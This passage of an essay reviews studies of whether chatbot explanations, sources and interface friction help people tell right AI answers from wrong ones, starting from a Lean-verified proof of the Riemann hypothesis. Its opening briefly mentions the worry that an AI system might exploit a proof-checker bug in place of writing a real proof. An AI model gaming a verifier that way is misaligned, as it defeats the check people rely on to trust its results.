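The fourth item involves more than one checker because any of them could have a bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and some worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used here, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

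#### The part that a person has to read

No program can confirm the first item, because what mathematicians mean by a statement isn't written in Lean. In a 2026 post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how Fermat's Last Theorem can be mistranslated into Lean. The theorem says that for whole numbers greater than zero, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. A natural way of writing this in Lean doesn't exclude zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the resulting statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

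A mismatch can also mean that the theorem proved is true but weaker than the one advertised. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. The Xena post reports that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code might well have assumed it did.

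For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has only about twenty lines to read, which state the hypothesis and its generalised versions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them. The main statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how that statement was written.

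#### Correct but not understood

Understanding the proof takes much more work than verifying it. Alpöge released it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of AI. Its 22 November version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, although the Lean code does prove what is needed. Three days later, others at Anthropic posted a far shorter version of the proof that also passed every check, but at about 76,000 lines it would still take a long time to read.

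So mathematicians can see that the answer is right but not why, which is transparency in only one of its two senses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the opposite case, from the day of Alpöge's announcement, when another mathematician published a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written by a person for people to read. An expert had been studying it for months. Within about eight hours, several readers using AI models reported problems in it.

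A reader may also trust a readable explanation because it comes with a proof, even if the proof has little to do with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results, on the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is sound. Similarly, a chatbot could run correct code and then explain the result incorrectly, and a user who knew the code had worked might trust the explanation too.

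Most people can't carry out these checks. They would need to know Lean and enough number theory to read the statement, and they would need a powerful computer to compile a large proof. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Everyone else is still delegating the check to the people who did it, though they have good reason to believe the result, since several groups checked it independently and published their methods.

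### Questions that resist checking

Fok and Weld connect their theory to older research on how groups solve problems. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found that on some mathematical problems, a group needs only one member who has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. Demonstration requires a shared language or system of rules, enough information to solve the problem, listeners who know enough to recognise a correct solution, and a solver with the ability, time and motivation to show it. Many everyday questions do not meet all of these conditions.

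The information needed to confirm a forecast doesn't exist yet. If a chatbot says the tenant has a 70% chance of winning in court, no explanation can prove that figure, and losing the case wouldn't disprove it. But an explanation can include how often tenants win similar cases and why hers might differ. She can check the win rate and judge the reasons against what she knows. Someone with many such forecasts could also check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

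Advice usually mixes checkable facts with aims that only the user knows. If a user asks whether to sue, the court fee and the time limit are facts, but how much stress she will accept for the money depends on her. A useful explanation separates the two, so that she can check the facts and weigh the stress herself. Fok and Weld also mention systems that present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one, which would suit this kind of question.

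Questions of taste and value have no demonstrably correct answer. If a chatbot recommends a film because it is slow and mostly dialogue, the user can check that the description is accurate and still decide that she would hate the film. If it recommends that she forgive an elderly landlord who kept her deposit, its reasons may include something she had overlooked, such as the low rent he charged her for years. She can confirm that the rent was low, but not that this outweighs the loss of the deposit.

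An explanation can also expose an obvious mistake, even when it can't confirm the answer. If the reply on suing mentioned the tenant's broken boiler and she had never had one, she would know that something had gone wrong. Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations help in this way less often than one might hope. An AI system can reach a wrong answer for a reason that seems sensible. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a reader who spots the bad reason may then reject the right answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake still has to answer the question from scratch.

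### The tenant's three reasons

All three reasons, as the chatbot gave them to the tenant, belong in the first row of the table of support because they are plausible but come with no quotation or source. The chatbot also had no information about where she lives, which a demonstration would need.

She can already check part of the argument about the deadline easily. She moved out six weeks ago, which is more than 30 days, and she can look through her post for a bill. But the 30-day limit and the date from which a landlord has to count are matters of law. To check those, she can tell the chatbot where she lives, ask for the exact wording of the rule with a link, and compare the quotation with the official text.

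The claim that a landlord who misses the deadline loses the whole deposit is harder to confirm, even with a source. The reader can find the sentence that sets the penalty, but that sentence can't rule out an exception further down or in another law. She could ask the chatbot to look for exceptions and quote any it finds. If it found none, that would reassure her somewhat, but less than a quotation would.

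Whether scuffs count as ordinary wear is partly a judgement. Official guidance might list scuffed walls as an example, which would nearly settle the question. Otherwise, the chatbot could at best quote the general rule and describe similar disputes, which she could then compare with photographs of her own walls.

She doesn't need to confirm all of this. If the deadline and the penalty are both correct and no exception applies, her landlord can't keep any of the deposit, whatever the state of the walls. She should therefore check those two first, especially since official texts are more likely to settle them. If the deadline turns out to be wrong, she will have caught an error in the explanation but still won't know whether he may keep the money, since the scuffs might be ordinary wear.

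## How explanations change what people accept

The tenant could check the deadline and the penalty before she writes to her landlord, or she could read the three reasons, find them sensible and send the email. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument for transparency assume that readers examine an explanation and so become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To test this, researchers show people the same kinds of answers with and without explanations. An explanation that informs people should help them discriminate between right and wrong answers, but one that makes them accept more of both has only reassured them.

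### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and was never told which answers were right.

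| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The scores are low because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the rows are more useful than the scores themselves.

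Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Averaged over the conditions with and without sources, they raised acceptance by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers therefore grew by about 2 points, too little to count as evidence that explanations helped people tell them apart.

Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one, while acceptance of right answers rose slightly. People were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw sources without an explanation. When they saw both, which many chatbots now provide, they accepted wrong answers nearly as often as when they saw the answer alone.

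Participants' ratings suggest that they didn't examine the explanations very critically. They gave Theta 5.52 out of 7 for how well it justified its answers when an explanation supported a right answer, and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Explanations also made them more confident and less curious. When Theta's answer was wrong, adding an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

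People spent only about 2 seconds longer on a right answer when it came with an explanation, and 10 seconds longer on a wrong one. Most people need more time than that to read a paragraph carefully, so they may have skimmed the explanations. But the evidence for this is weak, because people without an explanation wrote more follow-up questions, which also takes time.

Careful reading would not have exposed most of the errors, but three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as around 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. So some people noticed, but most accepted the answer even though the explanation contained what they needed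 to reject it.

The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, which may have been easier than the others. Acceptance was only slightly lower than for wrong answers with no explanation (73.2%), so a visible contradiction may do little more than cancel out the reassurance an explanation provides.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. When people clicked at least one, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones. When they had sources but didn't click, they accepted right and wrong answers at about the same rate (74.8% and 75.8%). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Even when they clicked, people still accepted almost two thirds of wrong answers, although the sources were relevant and mostly accurate.

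Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, using as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up with the same wrong answer. The participants then tried the questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. The sample is tiny, but if the tenant reacted the same way, asking for a fuller explanation would be more likely to make her surer of the deadline than to change her mind.

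### Longer and more persuasive explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, report that people overestimated how often a language model was right when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Changing the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence made people's confidence more realistic and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues got little benefit from a similar change. Such wording can help only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the chatbot were confident about a wrong deadline, the tenant would get no warning.

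In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. In their study, 320 people each made 20 predictions, either about whether students had passed a course or whether people in a US census earned more than a certain amount. For each prediction, participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation, while three other groups read explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. All participants learned after each choice whether they had been right.

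People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated language, seem to have put some people off, and people took longer to decide after reading them. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as explanations became more persuasive.

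Explanations made people rely on the model more but didn't make them more accurate, and an exploratory analysis suggests why. People without explanations followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. People given explanations followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. The model generated its explanations from the same facts that participants had in the table, so the explanations gave them little to check.

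Average accuracy is a poor test of whether explanations inform people, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by *x* percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right a share *a* of the time, accuracy changes by

(2*a* − 1) × *x*

If an AI system is right 70% of the time, a 5-point increase in acceptance raises users' accuracy by 2 points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same increase raises accuracy by 4.5 points. A company that tested explanations on a very accurate chatbot could therefore find that the explanations improved users' answers, even though they had only made users more willing to accept whatever the chatbot said.

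### Displayed reasoning, and reasons people agree with

Some chatbots display "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a difficult feeling, and the chatbot gave them advice. One group first saw five seconds of "thinking" that stressed expertise, such as an intention to rely on evidence-based strategies. A second group saw a version that stressed emotional support, and a third saw none.

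The researchers generated this text with a separate prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, and used the same prompt for the advice in all three groups. The display therefore didn't show how the chatbot had arrived at its advice or give reasons for it. Yet people who saw the expert version rated the chatbot at 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for people who saw no thinking. One participant wrote that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the display contained no sources.

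This supports Lack and colleagues' suspicion that displayed reasoning can make a chatbot seem more trustworthy without giving users better grounds for trust. But only one of the four items in the rating was about trust, and ratings of competence did not differ significantly. The group that saw no thinking also got its advice without the five-second pause, which some participants took as a sign of careful thought. The questions had no right answers, and Cox and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the advice. Reasoning that discusses the user's problem might be more informative than these statements of good intentions.

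Readers might also accept advice because its reasons match their own values. Park and colleagues separated agreement with an adviser's reasons from agreement with its recommendation. When two advisers recommended the option that a participant's values favoured, it made no detectable difference to whom the participant chose to ask whether the advisers' reasons also appealed to those values. The adviser that matched on both reasons and recommendation received 31% of choices, and the one that matched only on its recommendation received 29%.

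The most popular adviser used the person's values to argue for the option the person opposed. No adviser in the study argued for that option from the competing value, so people may have liked the reasons or just wanted to hear the other side. When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted by about 13 points towards the adviser that matched both their values and their preferred option. Participants only chose between advisers, so the study doesn't show whether agreeing with a chatbot's reasons makes people accept more of its mistakes.

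### Evidence on the same page

Following a link takes more effort than reading a paragraph already on the screen. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that effort by putting two evidence documents on the same page, where participants could open them with a click. The 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty as a percentage. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage restated in a sentence.

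| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The explanations made no detectable difference. All three groups told correct answers from incorrect ones far better than Theta's users did, but the experiments differ in many ways, and choosing "do more research" is an easier way to turn down an answer than committing to the opposite one.

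Participants who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. Of those without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 57% of those given explanations of the verdict and 55% of those given explanations of the uncertainty. Explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the evidence without making people worse at spotting wrong verdicts. The explanations may have summarised the evidence well enough, or participants may have learned enough from opening one document. Some participants also used the explanations critically, including one who reported being able to "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading them.

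The study's task encouraged people to evaluate the AI. In an early pilot, participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, which made judging the system the purpose of the task. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help mainly wants to get her deposit back, rather than to evaluate the chatbot.

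### When checking is cheaper than solving

In these studies, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers or had no clear effect on it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments showing that explanations can also reduce it. The researchers argue that people choose, often unconsciously, between solving a problem alone, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it. Each strategy has drawbacks, such as effort and time, and benefits, such as a better chance of being right. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking quick and easy enough that people prefer it to the other two strategies.

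The choice between checking and accepting can be put in a simple formula. Checking is worthwhile if

*v* × (*p*<sub>check</sub> − *p*<sub>accept</sub>) > *c*

where *v* is the value of being right, the two *p*'s are the person's estimates of her chance of being right with each strategy, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time and that a check would catch every error. If a right answer earns her 20 cents, as it did for the paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, checking is worth only 2 cents. If a deposit of £1,000 depends on the answer, it is worth £100.

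The model leads to three predictions about overreliance. Explanations should reduce it more on problems that are harder to solve alone. They should also reduce it more when they are easier to check. And people should accept fewer wrong answers when more money is at stake.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested one exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, with 340 people, half saw only the suggested exit and half also saw the route to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall.

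The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong exits on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no detectable difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. The researchers had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 mazes too, so their first prediction was only partly right.

On the largest mazes, the highlighted route also made people more accurate overall. The routes seem to have helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If they had only made people more suspicious of an AI system that is right 80% of the time, people would have rejected many right answers and probably done worse.

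Later studies varied how easy the route was to check. Directions in words ("left, up, right") took more work to follow than a line on the maze, while a change of colour where the route crossed a wall made the mistake obvious. The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance. In a final study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

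These results show that explanations can work, but the conditions favoured them. Every wrong route contained an error that anyone could see, and participants had practised with feedback. Explanations of this kind let a reader check the answer, as Fok and Weld require. The reasons the tenant received don't let her check the answer, and finding the official rule still takes her as long as it did before.

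By the same formula, an explanation could also make matters worse. If the three reasons convince her that the chatbot is 95% likely to be right instead of 90%, the value of checking falls from £100 to £50 while the cost stays the same, so she may decide not to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this effect, because they tried to keep trust constant in their experiments. But it would explain why Theta's users asked fewer follow-up questions when they had an explanation, and why Warren and colleagues' participants opened fewer documents.

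#### Code and citations

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a chatbot's text is easy to check. People rated statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, and another also saw the computer code behind them and its output. A third saw panels, which the researchers call citations, that listed the steps and results behind each figure.

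In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten statements, all of them correct. The average rating was 0.93 for statements alone, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. The code and citations could have helped people judge the statements or just reassured them, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two because there were no wrong statements to reject. In the second experiment, with another 90 people, four of the ten statements were wrong.

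| What people saw | Rating of right statements | Rating of wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| With code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| With citations | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The citations may be less impressive than they look, because they also marked each wrong figure in red. A participant could follow the colours without reading any of the steps, and if she did, she was relying on a second system that was right every time.

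The code had no such marks, so the improvement there is better evidence that people examined what they saw. More than half of the 30 people who saw code were beginners at programming or had never programmed, but they may still have been able to compare a statement with the output. For example, one wrong statement gave a ratio as over 2,000 when the code had correctly calculated 1,844, and comparing two numbers takes little effort. Still, the group's average rating of wrong statements was close to the middle of the scale, which suggests more uncertainty about the errors than rejection of them. Law and colleagues also measured ratings, and someone who doubts a figure may still use it.

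#### Too much information?

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a different reason why explanations fail. On their account, explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory. If there is too much information, people lose their sense of control and stop engaging. In their model, the trend in a person's sense of control at information level *I* is

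μ(*I*) = μ₀ − β*I* − γ*I*²

where μ₀, β and γ are positive numbers. The trend is upwards when there is little information and turns downwards beyond some threshold.

The evidence for the model comes only from computer simulations that assume its equations, so it can't show whether people behave this way. The model also fits badly with the experiments above. In the model, falling acceptance of AI advice is a sign that people are disengaging, but explanations raised acceptance in the studies by Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues. Overload might still explain why people took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations.

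### Informing one reader and reassuring another

These results suggest that the effect of an explanation depends partly on whether the reader is evaluating the answer or delegating the question. When evaluating the reply, the tenant can use the reason about the deadline to work out what to look up, but if she is delegating the question, the same reason may only make her feel that the chatbot knows the law.

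The contradictory explanation about Brazil comes closest to showing this. It contained everything needed to reject the answer, and some readers used it to do so, including one who pointed out that the figures given were closer to 50% than to two thirds. Most people who read contradictory explanations still accepted the answers. The same text therefore informed only some readers, who may have differed from the others in arithmetic ability as well as in how they approached the task.

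Landes and colleagues' findings on moral dilemmas are also consistent with this, since participants seemed to look at the reasons mainly for signs that something was wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the system more reported using its explanations more often, while those who trusted it less used the evidence more often. Both correlations were small, and participants rated their trust after the task.

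However, much of the evidence has other explanations. The highlighted mazes may have helped people, when Theta's paragraphs did not, because people can see that a line through a wall is wrong but can't tell from a consistent paragraph that its facts are false. If so, only the text matters, and readers may all approach it in the same way.

Readers might also examine an explanation carefully and be misled by it. Someone who knows nothing about deposit law has some grounds for becoming more confident after reading three consistent reasons, particularly if the chatbot is usually right. So the higher acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that people failed to read the explanations. They may have examined them, as premise 3 assumes, without getting better at rejecting wrong answers.

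The difference between people who clicked sources and people who didn't is also hard to interpret, because those who clicked may have known more or cared more about being right. The effect of pay in the maze experiments doesn't have this problem, but better-paid people may have solved more mazes themselves instead of checking the AI's route.

### An experiment that could separate these accounts

A better test would randomly assign both the text and the reader's task. Half of the participants would earn money for every question they completed, which would make delegation attractive. The other half would earn money for every wrong answer they caught and lose some for every right answer they rejected. Everyone would see the same mix of right and wrong answers, with one of four kinds of text:

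- no explanation
- filler that restates the answer at the length of an explanation
- reasons whose errors, if any, nobody could find without outside knowledge
- reasons whose errors, if any, contradict a short document on the same page

The accounts predict different results.

| Account | People paid to finish | People paid to catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| The effect depends on what the reader is doing | Filler and reasons both raise acceptance of right and wrong answers | Filler does little, and reasons with visible errors improve discrimination |
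| Only the text matters | Reasons with visible errors improve discrimination | The improvement is the same |
| Careful readers are misled | Reasons have little effect because people barely read them | Reasons with hidden errors raise acceptance of wrong answers the most |
| Any explanation reassures | Filler and reasons both raise acceptance | They raise it by the same amount |

More than one account could be partly right. Careful readers might catch the visible errors but be misled by the hidden ones. If so, paying people to evaluate would help with some explanations and do harm with others.

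The condition without an explanation is essential because people who are paid to catch errors will probably do better even when they see only an answer, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they had payment and feedback. So the researchers would have to measure how much each kind of text changed acceptance within each group, separately for right and wrong answers.

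## Interfaces designed to make users evaluate

Chatbot companies are unlikely to pay users for catching errors, but they can change what users see and what they have to do before accepting an answer. Most of these designs aim to reduce overreliance, which is easier than improving people's judgement. For example, a warning that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount reduces overreliance without making users better at telling them apart.

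### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff work through checklists or must name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces designed to make users evaluate an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. With one interface, people made their own choice before they saw the suggestion. With another they waited 30 seconds for it, and with the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, people also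 worked without AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. The researchers did not report the figures for questions the AI got right, but they can be roughly estimated from the others.

| | No AI | Explanation straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
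| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

By this estimate, forcing raised discrimination from about 8 points to about 19, so it did more than make people suspicious. But when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because the gains from forcing roughly offset the losses. With forcing, people made an estimated 5 or so more right choices per 100 questions where the AI was wrong, and about 4 fewer per 100 where it was right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, forcing would have led to nearly 4 fewer right choices per 100 questions overall.

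People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The three versions did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether committing to an answer first helps more than a pause does.

They also worried that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy effortful thinking. With forcing, the share of wrong suggestions these people followed fell from 77% to 57%. Among everyone else, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more than the other is mixed.

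Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to writing with AI. Some systems now show a plan of the steps they will take to produce a document. The study divided 214 participants into four groups. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group had to answer short questions about what its plan took for granted, and another about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none.

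The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Answering both sets of questions worked less well. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Discrimination also requires accepting good drafts, and people who question a plan's assumptions may reject more of them. Still, questions about assumptions would suit the tenant, because the chatbot's reply depends on the unstated assumption that its thirty-day rule applies where she lives.

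### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Users who answer first still get an AI recommendation to accept or reject. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed replacing recommendations with "evaluative AI", which points out the most plausible options and gives evidence for and against each. The user decides which options to explore. In the tenant's case, the system would list the evidence for her keeping the deposit and the evidence for her landlord keeping it, and leave the conclusion to her.

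*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the central part of this proposal with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age, education and whether they smoked, and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. One group had no AI. Other groups saw a statistical model's estimate, its evidence for and against a high income, or both. The evaluative AI group saw no estimate and had to click a button to see each side of the evidence.

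Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability that person *i* earned more than the median, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if they did and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per person | Facts mentioned when explaining their decisions |
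|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Estimate only | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

The evaluative AI group scored worst on average, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Of its 91 members, 57 (63%) looked at both sides of the evidence for all four people. They usually opened the two sides within seconds of each other.

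Afterwards, everyone described how they had made their estimates. People without AI mentioned about twice as many facts as the evaluative AI group, who reasoned much like people with other kinds of AI help. Short written answers are a crude measure of thinking, since someone may weigh ten facts and mention two, but there is no sign that the design made people think harder.

Kornowicz reports that Le and colleagues got a better result with a similar design, which improved people's decisions about house prices without slowing them down. Their task had only six features, and the interface displayed some evidence by default.

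The kind of evidence may matter more than the missing recommendation. Kornowicz's participants saw which facts had pushed the model's estimate up or down, but they couldn't tell from this whether the estimate was right. This kind of explanation mostly failed in the earlier experiments that Fok and Weld compiled. The tenant, by contrast, could check official guidance for and against her. Miller also had in mind important decisions, probably made by people who know the subject, whereas Kornowicz's participants were laypeople guessing strangers' incomes.

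### Friction at every turn

Chatbot users usually exchange several messages, so designers can also add friction to each exchange. Chen and Gero built six versions of a chatbot that did this and had 24 people use them to write short paragraphs on subjects such as nuclear power. Participants also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI, and rated how much each paragraph felt like their own. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2 out of 5.

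| Version | How it works | Increase in sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | The user must write at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
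| Less is More | The chatbot writes one sentence per turn | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 |

All six made the work more demanding and slower. People took about 3 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. On average, every version with friction took longer than writing without AI.

People remembered more of what they had written with most of the six versions than with the ordinary chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 without AI. Elenchus raised recall by 0.40 over the ordinary chatbot. User Echo did not improve recall, although it is the closest of the six to having users answer first.

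Some participants got round the friction. One padded prompts for Think Multiplier with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text. Others complained about how much they had to write for what they got back, including one who said that supplying 100 words to get back 50 was "not a good trade-off".

The writing topics needed no outside facts, so the experiment can't show whether friction helps people catch errors. Some kinds probably wouldn't. If the tenant had to hold down four keys to read her reply, she would still read the same wrong deadline. Requiring her to say where she lives would be more useful, because that information could change the answer.

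### Telling people how they use the chatbot

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. Metacognitive feedback tells users how they have been using a chatbot, without changing the chatbot itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports a study in which 704 people practised ten fraction problems and then took a test without AI. Most practised with an assistant that gave hints, and gave full answers only when explicitly asked.

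After each problem, some participants read a short AI-generated message that described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. It also suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but did not tell them to ask for less help.

People who practised with only the assistant asked for the full answer on 18% of problems and later got 62% of the test right. Those who also received feedback asked for the full answer on 13% of problems and got 67% of the test right. People who had practised without any AI got 65%. A fuller analysis of all the groups with an assistant supported both effects of feedback, but it used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Both results would have narrowly missed significance in two-sided tests.

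Feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. People who received it were about as likely as others to ask for at least one. But after asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

The researchers also tried awarding points. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used only hints or no help, but 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. This scoring made people use the assistant less but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. The points had no cash value, unlike the payments in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

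Metacognitive feedback reduced delegation in this study, but the assistant's answers were meant to be correct, so participants didn't have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also became no better at predicting their own scores or at knowing which of their answers were right. A chatbot could tell the tenant that she had accepted its last twenty answers without opening a source. That might prompt her to check the next one, but it wouldn't help her judge whether the deadline was wrong.

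### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

If a chatbot could tell when it was likely to be wrong, it could decline to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how users react to this. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing the AI's advice. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and this group got no advice on two of the decisions.

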